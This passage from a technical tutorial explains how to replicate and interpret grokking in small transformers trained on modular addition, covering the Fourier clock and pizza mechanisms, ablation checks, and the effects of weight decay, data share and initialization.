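| Yildirim, ten seeds | 113 | 30% | not given | 6,000–9,400 |
| 575-lab | 53 | 50% | 93 (99% accuracy) | 1,637 (90% accuracy) |
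| *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, three networks | 53 | 50% | not given | 800 (100% accuracy) |

All of these networks generalized, and the times the runs at p = 113 took to do so were within a factor of about three of each other. I am wary of reading more into the differences, because the thresholds and settings vary.

The two standard runs at p = 113 share every listed setting except the length of training, yet their networks generalized more than 3,000 epochs apart. That is a larger gap than a seed-to-seed deviation of 8% would suggest. The runs used different software, which may have started them with weights of different sizes. Even with the same configuration, seed and data split, an earlier run by 575-lab produced a different final network because of rounding differences on the GPU.

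At p = 53 and a weight decay of 1, Nanda and colleagues kept the training share at 30%, or about 843 pairs, and their networks never generalized. 575-lab used 1,404 pairs with the same modulus and weight decay, and its networks generalized within 1,637 epochs. A learner who changes only the modulus in the standard recipe should therefore expect the network not to generalize.

The 800-epoch run also took about half as many epochs as 575-lab's, but it took more steps (2,400 against 1,637) because it used batches of 512, which split the 1,404 training pairs into three steps per epoch. However, it also had to meet a stricter threshold.

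Learners can find more runs to compare with their own in *Federated grokking*, released in September 2026. Its table of 1,685 runs records when each network memorized and when it grokked, and includes one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Many of the runs split the training data among several simulated computers, so the ordinary runs are the better comparison.

### How the plot changes the impression

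Power and colleagues drew their famous graph with a logarithmic step axis, on which every factor of ten takes up the same width. If the axis runs from 1 to 1,000,000, the climb between 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps fills one sixth of it and looks steep. On a linear axis, the same climb would fill nine tenths of the width and look slow, and the 1,000 steps of memorization would be too narrow to see.

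The standard recipe gives a more abrupt change. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the test loss dropped between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000. That span covers 11.5% of a linear axis of 40,000 epochs and less than 4% of a logarithmic one, so the drop looks fairly sudden on both.

The choice of vertical axis also affects how sudden the change looks. Suppose the probability of the right answer to one question rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a single wrong answer has the rest. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, 0.51 and 0.11. Accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1 between the second and third values, although the probability rises steadily. Liu found that the smaller network's curves looked smoother with squared error on the vertical axis than with accuracy.

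Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the test loss also drops sharply. In Ootani's runs, it stayed near 2.30, the value for guessing among ten answers, for a few hundred epochs and then collapsed. The weights may change more gradually. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) tracks the weights of a network trained on a simpler task with strings of 1s and 0s. Most of the weights moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one, and the test loss fell when weight decay removed the last weights attached to irrelevant digits.

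On a linear axis, losses of 0.01 and 0.0000001 both look like zero, so training seems to be over while the loss is still falling by factors of ten. A logarithmic axis shows this fall, but it gives most of the space to these tiny losses. It makes sense to plot accuracy and loss side by side, with the loss drawn on both kinds of axis.

Averaging several seeds into one curve can also make the transition look more gradual than it is. Ootani's ten seeds transitioned at different times, between about epochs 320 and 760, so their average would climb over more than 400 epochs even if each network changed quickly. Drawing a thin line for each seed avoids this.

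### Telling a failed run from an unfinished one

At epoch 5,000, a run that will generalize can have the same accuracy curves as one that never will, so it is easy to stop too early. When Yildirim lowered the learning rate to 0.0001, all ten LayerNorm networks eventually generalized, but the earliest did so at epoch 32,800 and the average was epoch 54,160. Most of them would have looked like failures if training had stopped at epoch 40,000. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues report that networks trained on 10% or 20% of the table did not grok within 40,000 epochs, but those networks might have grokked with longer training.

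Some checks can help before spending more computer time:

- **Training accuracy.** It should be close to 100% within a few hundred epochs under the standard recipe. If it isn't, there is probably a bug, or the weight decay is so strong that the network can't learn anything, which Pearce and colleagues observed in their simpler task.
- **The data.** There should be 3,830 training questions and 8,939 test questions, with no overlap and correct answers. If test accuracy rises together with training accuracy from the start, some test questions may have leaked into the training set, or the training share may be too large.
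- **The size of the weights.** In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of the squared weights fell slowly after memorization and then sharply as the test loss dropped. If it keeps growing, weight decay is probably missing or too weak.
- **Hidden progress.** The finished network relies on a few key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed these from its outputs and found that the training loss without them rose thousands of epochs before the test loss improved. Nobody knows the key frequencies of an unfinished network in advance, but a learner can remove each of the 56 possible ones in turn and track the largest resulting loss.
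- **A longer run.** If the other checks look normal, the learner can continue from the last saved copy. The copy should include AdamW's running averages as well as the weights, since restarting the optimizer from scratch changes the run.

A run should count as a success only if test accuracy stays high for several evaluations in a row, because Yildirim's networks went through large swings in test accuracy before they settled.

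Showing that a setting works also takes more than one seed. If five out of five seeds grok, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still extends down to 57%, and with ten out of ten it extends down to 72%. Ootani's early single runs had suggested that training on a GPU suppressed grokking. When Ootani compared 100 matched pairs of runs, the device changed the outcome in 19 pairs, but there was no detectable difference in the overall success rate.

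## Checking what the modular-addition network has learned

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. A learner can work through this method by hand before looking for it in a trained network.

### Adding angles on a circle

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2π/p, and has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b moves the point further round by the angle wb. A full turn leads back to the start, so the point lands on the position of (a + b) mod p.

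The numbers can also go around the circle in larger steps. With w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency, each number sits k places further along than the one before it. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because frequency 113 − k is the mirror image of frequency k.

For each frequency it uses, the network goes through three steps:

1. The embedding represents a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
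2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from the different frequencies to get the logits. Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies.

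Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and the number 6 has (0.623, −0.782). Step 2 gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is where the number 2 sits on the circle. Step 3 then compares this point with each candidate:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
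| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. The other two frequencies place those neighbours far from 2, and with all three frequencies every wrong answer scores −0.5.

With p = 113, the points are much closer together. A single frequency gives the best wrong answers a score of cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 below the right answer's. Because 113 is prime, this gap is the same at every frequency, but the answers that come close differ. At frequency 14 they are the ones 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. They score 0.998 there and −0.990 at frequency 35. Answers 16 away do well at both (0.994 and 0.961), so the network needs a third frequency,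 such as 52, where they score −0.65. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently with the digits swapped.)

Nanda and colleagues' main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.59. That gap is more than 1,500 times as large as the gap with one frequency. To reach the network's test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 10,000, while a network with these five would have to multiply them by about 7. Weight decay penalizes the large weights needed to multiply scores by 10,000.

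### Where the multiplication happens

Step 3 only multiplies by constants, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and most parts of a transformer only add and scale.

Attention can form some of the products of waves that the network needs. In the main network, the share of attention that each head gives to *a* is roughly 0.5 plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. The head multiplies this share by values that also contain waves. Two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, form products this way. The other two both use frequency 42 and mostly make the embedding's waves larger. The MLP's neurons have to form the remaining products.

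Step 2 needs the product cos(wa)cos(wb), and it isn't obvious how ReLU neurons can compute it. Balcells accepted this step without checking it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer explanation. ReLU(x) equals half of x + |x|. Across many neurons whose waves start at evenly spread points, the x parts cancel and the |x| parts remain. The function |x| behaves much like x², and squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb).

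They tested this on a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23, by replacing the ReLU with other functions after training. With |x| or x², the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

### Four lines of evidence

A Fourier transform can express any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network proves nothing by itself. The evidence is that the network uses only a few frequencies. A perfect lookup table, which gives the right answer one score and every other answer the same lower score, contains all 56 frequencies in equal strength. The p = 7 table shows this on a small scale.

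Nanda and colleagues first applied the Fourier transform to the embedding, treating each of its 128 rows as a list of 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable strength, which rules out an embedding that gives every number an unrelated vector. Their presence in the embedding doesn't show that the network relies on them. Later parts of the network used five, the key frequencies, but the sixth played no significant part.

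They then looked at how the neurons affect the logits. Multiplying the unembedding by the MLP's second matrix gives one matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. Its rank could be as high as 113, but it is approximately 10, because ten directions are enough to reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. These directions are a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Along them, the neurons' values closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which account for 93–98% of the variation between questions. This rules out a network that has waves for a and b separately but gets its answer from something else.

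Combining the two matrices leaves out the path that carries information around the MLP. Blocking that path left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to only 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. Learners should repeat this test on their own network before relying on the combined matrix.

The third check is whether the pattern holds in single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only waves of one frequency and their products accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The pattern therefore doesn't come from averaging over many unrelated neurons. The formula fits the other 79 less well, so the account explains less about them.

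These three checks describe the network without changing it. For the fourth, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of it:

| Change to the main network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' values | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
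| Replace the logits with five weighted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. This rules out the possibility that the waves are a by-product and the network computes its answer some other way. Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss, presumably because the other components were adding small errors. This improvement is large as a percentage, but the original loss was already close to zero, so the rise to 5.27 is more convincing evidence. In the four other seeds, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it.

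A beginner should start with the embedding's spectrum, which takes a few lines of code and requires no understanding of the MLP. The next step is to remove the strongest frequencies from the logits and then, as a control, remove the same number of weak ones, which should not hurt performance. If both removals have the same effect, either the code or the choice of frequencies is wrong. Choosing the frequencies from the combined output matrix, as Nanda and colleagues did for their other seeds, is safer because the embedding can contain frequencies the network doesn't use. The beginner can leave individual neurons until last.

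Learners can also test their code on the saved network that Nanda and colleagues released. On this network, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, obtained 100% accuracy on all 12,769 questions and a loss of 2.4122 × 10⁻⁷. They then fed it points between the whole numbers. If its MLP added angles exactly, a tiny circle of inputs would come out as a circle, but the circles typically came out as ellipses about twice as long as they were wide. At frequency 42, the MLP also reversed their orientation at 21% of the points tested. This distortion was almost unrelated to how clearly the right answer won. The trigonometric formulas therefore describe well how the network answers whole-number questions, but its parts don't follow them exactly.

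### Restricted and excluded loss

The ablations also show what happens during the long period before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues turned them into two progress measures and applied these to checkpoints saved during training.

The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. A low value means those waves are enough to get the answers right. The excluded loss is the loss on the training questions after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. A low value means the network can answer those questions without the waves, which is possible only if it has memorized the answers.

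| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops |

During circuit formation, the training and test loss curves barely move, but the network increasingly uses sine and cosine waves, rather than memorized answers, to compute its outputs on training examples. The test loss stays high because the memorized part still adds misleading scores on unseen examples. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes that part and the test loss drops. This is when the network appears to grok, but most of the general method is already in place by then.

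The ranges for the last two phases come from one run, and the other seeds went through these phases at different times. Both measures also need the key frequencies of the finished network, so they help explain a transition afterwards but don't predict when it will happen.

A measure that doesn't require key frequencies also changes early. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the 256 neurons of the first layer. When the networks had just fitted their training set, the spread was almost perfectly even. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it was as uneven as if only about 60–67% of the neurons were in use, and it changed little after that.

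The division into phases may not carry over to other networks. A paper by He and colleagues also describes three stages, but divides training into memorization followed by two stages of generalization. Their network's weights kept growing during the first generalization stage, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network shrank during circuit formation.

While the network studied by He and colleagues was memorizing, it also correctly answered its training questions with the two numbers swapped. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for small early rises in test accuracy, but doesn't confirm it for transformers, because this network adds the vectors for the two numbers at the start and so gives the same answer to a + b and b + a.

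### Why the key frequencies differ

A learner who follows the standard recipe with a new seed should not expect to find 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues' other four seeds ended up with these key frequencies:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

The task doesn't favour one set of frequencies over another. Doubling every number modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct but turns a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 28. Because the network receives its inputs as abstract symbols, this relabelling makes no difference to it, so the random starting weights and the choice of training questions must determine which frequencies it learns. This argument depends on 113 being prime. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained modulo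 66 tend to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66.

They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, which explains why a handful is enough. For p = 113, their formula implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of leaving a gap of more than 0.4 between the right answer and every other answer. With one frequency, the gap is 0.0015.

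The formulas also fit some networks better than others. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the table, it used only two key frequencies, and the cosine formula accounted for 64% of the variation in its logits, compared with 95% in the main network. The 80% network was still more than 99.95% accurate.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A different seed changes the frequencies, but a change to the architecture may change the method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed so that every token always counted equally. Fixing the attention removes one way of multiplying. Both kinds learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles. Those with ordinary attention appeared to add angles as described above, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock algorithm.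 Those with fixed attention used a method the researchers called the Pizza.

The Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which slice of the pizza the average is in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce, but no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

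The first factor makes the method weak when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre and the slice is hard to identify. In the p = 7 example, 3 and 6 are nearly opposite at frequency 1, where the factor is only 0.22. At frequencies 2 and 3 it is 0.90 and 0.62, so the three frequencies together still give the right answer a score of 1.75 and any other answer at most 0.22. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained Pizza network, whose accuracy was 32.8% with one circle left in its embedding and 91.4% with three.

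"The Clock and the Pizza" tells the methods apart with a measure called distance irrelevance, the share of the variation in the right answer's logit that remains among questions with the same a − b. It was 0.17 in the paper's example of a Pizza network and 0.85 in its example of a Clock network. A learner can calculate it from the logits alone. The paper also reports experiments that blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks learned the Clock method once the share of ordinary attention was high enough, and wider networks needed a higher share.

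Many of their networks matched neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the number embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and compared the values entering the MLP's neurons. In both networks, the values for a single frequency formed a flat disc, which is the Pizza's pattern. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention were also nearly indistinguishable from those with fixed attention. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't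 arise in practice.

Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the logits, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrated on the inputs to the neurons. A learner could therefore find a Pizza-like disc in a network whose logits look like a Clock's.

Results from networks without attention also make the labels less informative. Sager and colleagues' networks receive the two numbers side by side and have no attention to do the multiplying, yet their distance irrelevance was about 0.98, well inside the Clock's range. In networks of a similar design, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons' overall activity hardly depends on a − b. A high score therefore shows that the distance between a and b has little effect on the logits, but it doesn't show how the network multiplies.

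McCracken and colleagues argue that all these variants follow one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in the way 91 can, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. Frequency 14 favours the right answer and those 8 or 16 away from it, while frequency 35 favours the right answer and those 42 away, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

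To support their claim that these networks share one abstract algorithm, McCracken and colleagues fitted simple waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The networks usually stayed accurate when these waves replaced the neurons. This evidence covers many settings, but the networks count as sharing an algorithm partly because it is described so abstractly. The description leaves open how a network combines a and b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ, so two networks can share the algorithm and still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues describe.

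He and colleagues describe the combination of frequencies as a majority vote. In their network for addition modulo 23, each neuron specializes in one frequency and gives a noisy score to every answer. Across 512 neurons with evenly spread starting points, most of the noise cancels, leaving a high score for the right answer and two smaller false peaks at the remainders of 2a and 2b. In the p = 7 example, this version squares the Pizza's factor, and the three frequencies together give 1.25 to the right answer, 0.375 to 5 and 6, and −0.5 to the rest. The false peaks are at 6, which is twice 3, and at 5, which is the remainder of twice 6.

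This network used all 11 available frequencies, while Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every frequency, and that adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, though they don't know why. When a network uses every frequency, the overall spectrum can't rule out a lookup table, so the check on single neurons matters more.

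### When a network differs from the published one

The key frequencies are not a useful target to match, because other seeds of the same experiment produce different ones, or three instead of five. The number of neurons involved is not a useful target either. Sager and colleagues found the same Fourier method in networks that effectively used between about 154 and 254 of the 256 neurons in a layer, depending on the training procedure.

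If no small set of frequencies stands out, the learner should first check the setup. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout used five to nine key frequencies, and their embeddings had no clean spectrum. A different task can also hide the pattern. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) examined transformers trained on modular multiplication, where earlier work had reported that networks use all frequencies. Nguyen attributes that result to the order of the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. With the numbers in that order, multiplying them means adding their positions, and the spectrum becomes sparse again.

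The ablations should decide whether the replication has succeeded. If the network fails when its key frequencies are removed and still works when only those frequencies are kept, the result supports the published account, whichever frequencies they are. If an accurate network trained with the standard recipe fails this test, the learner should run the same code on the saved network from the paper. If the code doesn't reproduce the published losses there, it has a bug. Otherwise, the learner's network probably uses a different method, which is worth reporting.

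## How weight decay, data, initialization and precision change grokking

Changing a single setting in the standard recipe can make a replication of grokking fail. The network may memorize its training data and never generalize, or it may generalize so early that there is no delay to study.

### Weight decay

AdamW's weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction γλ at every step. With the standard learning rate (γ = 0.001) and weight decay (λ = 1), a weight halves about every 693 steps (ln 2 ÷ 0.001) if gradient updates don't counteract the decay. Halving takes about 2,310 steps with λ = 0.3 and about 231 with λ = 3.

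When Nanda and colleagues set weight decay (λ) to 0, their network fitted its training examples but never generalized. The excluded loss, which rises as a network comes to rely on its key frequencies, did not rise, so the network apparently never began to learn the Fourier method.

They also trained networks with λ = 0.3 and λ = 3, but their appendix contradicts itself about the results. It states that less decay makes grokking slower, yet the averages in the same sentence show less decay making it faster, with grokking taking around 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1 and 20,000 at 3. The caption of the accompanying graph also states that less decay makes grokking slower.

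In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained the same network on the same share of the table with many values of λ. The time to generalize was proportional to 1/λ across roughly two orders of magnitude, although some seeds were consistently slower than others. If λ = 1 takes 5,000–10,000 epochs, this rule predicts 17,000–33,000 at 0.3 and 1,700–3,300 at 3. The published 20,000 and 3,000 fit these ranges if they are swapped, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the write-up. A learner can check this with one run at each setting, about 12 minutes in total at the speed 575-lab reported for an L4.

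The rule has a simple derivation. If decay acts alone, the overall size of the weights shrinks from W₀ as W₀e^(−γλt), so reaching a smaller size W takes

t = ln(W₀/W) / (γλ)

steps. This can't be the whole delay, because halving the weights would take only 693 steps and the standard network needs around 10,000. Liu and colleagues suggest that for much of that time the gradient almost cancels the decay, and the network drifts slowly towards the general solution. The drift is still proportional to γλ.

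The learning rate appears in the same place in the formula as the decay, so dividing it by six should make generalization take six times as long. Yildirim's LayerNorm networks generalized between epochs 6,000 and 9,400 at a learning rate of 0.0006, which implies a range of about 36,000 to 56,000 at 0.0001. The measured average at that rate was 54,160.

Increasing weight decay speeds up grokking only up to a point. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) examines the limits with 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, using squared-error loss and plain gradient descent. It sorts the runs into four outcomes and gives an example of each. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

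| Outcome | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps for an unused weight to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 24,200 |
| Grokking | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 2,480 |
| Forgetting (fits the training set, then loses it) | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 387 |
| No fitting | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 127 |

In the last example, the problem may be the very large learning rate rather than the decay. The map also labels a run as grokking whenever both accuracies end above 90%, even without a delay between them, so some of its "grokking" runs may be ordinary generalization.

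*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that weight decay mattered more than any other setting it tested and that only a narrow range of values worked well. In five configurations of width 512, networks generalized when the root-mean-square weight had fallen to about 0.022. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reached that size 6.9 times sooner than those with ReLU. Reaching that size may not be what causes generalization, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization as unclear, and some networks grok while their weights grow.

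The effect of a given λ depends on the optimizer. Sager and colleagues used a decay of 0.001 with the older form of Adam, which adds the decay term to the gradient. In AdamW, with the same decay and a learning rate of 0.001, an unused weight would take about 693,000 steps to halve. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, report that AdamW generally needs about 1,000 times as much decay as Adam to produce the same results. This is probably because Adam rescales gradients. Once a network has fitted its training set, the gradient is very small and consists mostly of the decay term, which Adam scales up to nearly a full step.

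### Training data and modulus

At p = 113 and λ = 1, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 10% or 20% of the table, grokking at 30–50%, and immediate generalization at 60% or more. The networks memorized at about the same speed in every case, so extra data shortened the delay by making them generalize earlier.

One informal explanation is that a memorizing network needs more total weight for each additional training example, while the general method needs the same amount however many examples there are. Above some number of examples, the general method therefore needs less weight than memorizing. Grokking would occur a little above that number, where the general method needs only slightly less weight and memorizing is much easier to find.

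Liu and colleagues trained networks with the overall size of the weights held fixed, at many different sizes, and estimated that the smallest workable training set for this network is about 25% of the table. This suggests that more epochs would not have helped the runs at 20%.

The modulus changes the amount of data along with the task:

| Modulus | Training share | Pairs | Weight decay | Result |
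|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 1 | never generalizes |
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 5 | groks |
| 109 | 30% | 3,564 | 1 | groks, as at 113 |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | 8,040 or 16,080 | 1 | never generalizes |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 1 | generalizes at once |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | six values from 0.3 to 8 | generalizes at once |

At p = 53, there are so few training examples that the model can memorize them with small weights, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that only stronger weight decay favors the general method over memorization. More data also leads the model to generalize, as 575-lab showed by training on half of the table.

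Nanda and colleagues report that they could not get grokking at p = 401, but their networks trained on 30% of the table learned the task well, without the delay. Their explanation is that 30% of a larger table is much more data. That can't be the whole explanation, because 10% of the table at p = 401 is more examples than the entire table at p = 113, and the networks trained on that 10% failed. They tried nothing between 10% and 20%, so that is a good range for a learner to search for grokking at this modulus.

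The encoding of the input numbers also matters. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) replaced the 113-entry one-hot vectors with a random string of 14 binary digits for each number. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without any weight decay. Storing a separate answer for each pair is harder with these shorter codes than with one-hot vectors.

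### Dropout and L1 penalties

Regularizers other than weight decay can also produce grokking. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout on the MLP's neurons, and all three seeds grokked when the chance of switching off a neuron was 0.2 or 0.5. Dropout networks seemed to take much longer, and those at 0.2 ended at about 99.6% accuracy with test losses of 0.2–0.45, about a million times higher than the standard network's.

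An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which tends to push many weights to exactly zero. None of the L1 runs grokked. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the Fourier method must be spread over many neurons, which weight decay and dropout encourage and an L1 penalty discourages. However, they tried only strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and a much weaker penalty might behave differently. The L1 penalty also differed from weight decay in that its gradient passed through Adam, which weight decay bypasses.

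### The size of the starting weights

In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed that grokking happens when a network starts with weights that are too large. To test this, they trained networks while rescaling the weights to a fixed overall size after every step, and recorded the final losses for each size. Plotted against size, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small weights and near zero for everything larger. The test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with weights above that range fits its training set almost immediately. Because the training loss is flat there, the gradient barely changes the weights, and the test loss stays high until weight decay shrinks them into the middle range.

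In one experiment, a small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. When its weights started at twice their usual size, it never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a weight decay of 1. When the weights started at half their usual size, it generalized quickly at all three settings.

Larger starting weights also produced grokking on ordinary data, provided the training set was small. Networks grokked when recognizing handwritten digits from 1,000 images instead of 60,000, and when classifying film reviews with starting weights six times the usual size, although the delays were less dramatic. A network that predicted a property of molecules grokked with starting weights three times the usual size and no weight decay, which Liu and colleagues attributed to some implicit form of regularization.

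Networks trained on modular addition grok even from ordinary starting weights. One explanation is that a network has to learn roughly p² separate cases while its vectors for the numbers are in no useful order, but only about p once they are well arranged. Weights of a suitable size for the unordered vectors are then too large for the arranged ones. In the standard transformer at p = 113, the overall weight size rose during memorization, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Holding it at 0.8 times the usual starting size throughout training almost eliminated the delay.

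This makes a good exercise because it needs only two changes to the code, multiplying the starting weights by a constant and rescaling them after each step. A smaller network is enough for the first change. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) uses addition modulo 17, with 158 training pairs and starting weights five times the usual size. In a single seed, the network fitted its training set after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500, a 26-fold delay.

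### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, accepted that large starting weights delay generalization but disagreed about why. Their explanation relies on a distinction between two ways of training. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the network's output is approximately

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

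In lazy training, the weights barely move, and the network fits its training set by recombining the random features it started with. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. One account of grokking is that the network first fits the training set lazily and only later learns features suited to the task. On this account, grokking requires three conditions: the starting features suit the task poorly, there is enough data to generalize but not so much that test loss follows training loss, and training starts out lazy.

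Large starting weights make a network lazy, and so does multiplying its output by a large constant, because tiny changes in the weights then change the output a lot. To separate the two explanations, Kumar and colleagues kept the starting weights the same and varied only the constant. In the standard transformer on modular addition, larger constants made grokking more dramatic, and at 0.15 the delay almost disappeared. A replication should, like theirs, subtract the network's initial output before multiplying and divide the learning rate by the square of the constant. Otherwise a large constant also acts as a much larger learning rate.

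They also found a network that grokked while its weights grew, which Liu and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover. It had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table, with a squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

Later theory has mostly built on this picture. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase that moves towards the rich solution. In this analysis, weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. I find this the more convincing account of why the initial size of the weights matters, since it also predicts what happens when the weights keep their usual size. It offers little detail on exact timing, and Kumar and colleagues concede that the role of optimizers such as Adam is poorly understood.

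### Which frequency wins in each neuron

The starting weights also influence what the network learns. Different seeds produce different key frequencies, and He and colleagues worked out in February 2026 how this happens in a single neuron.

Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of every frequency. Each frequency has a strength and a phase, which is the point at which its wave starts, in both the input and the output weights. Call the input phase φ and the output phase ψ. If the neuron squares its input, it produces the product

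2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

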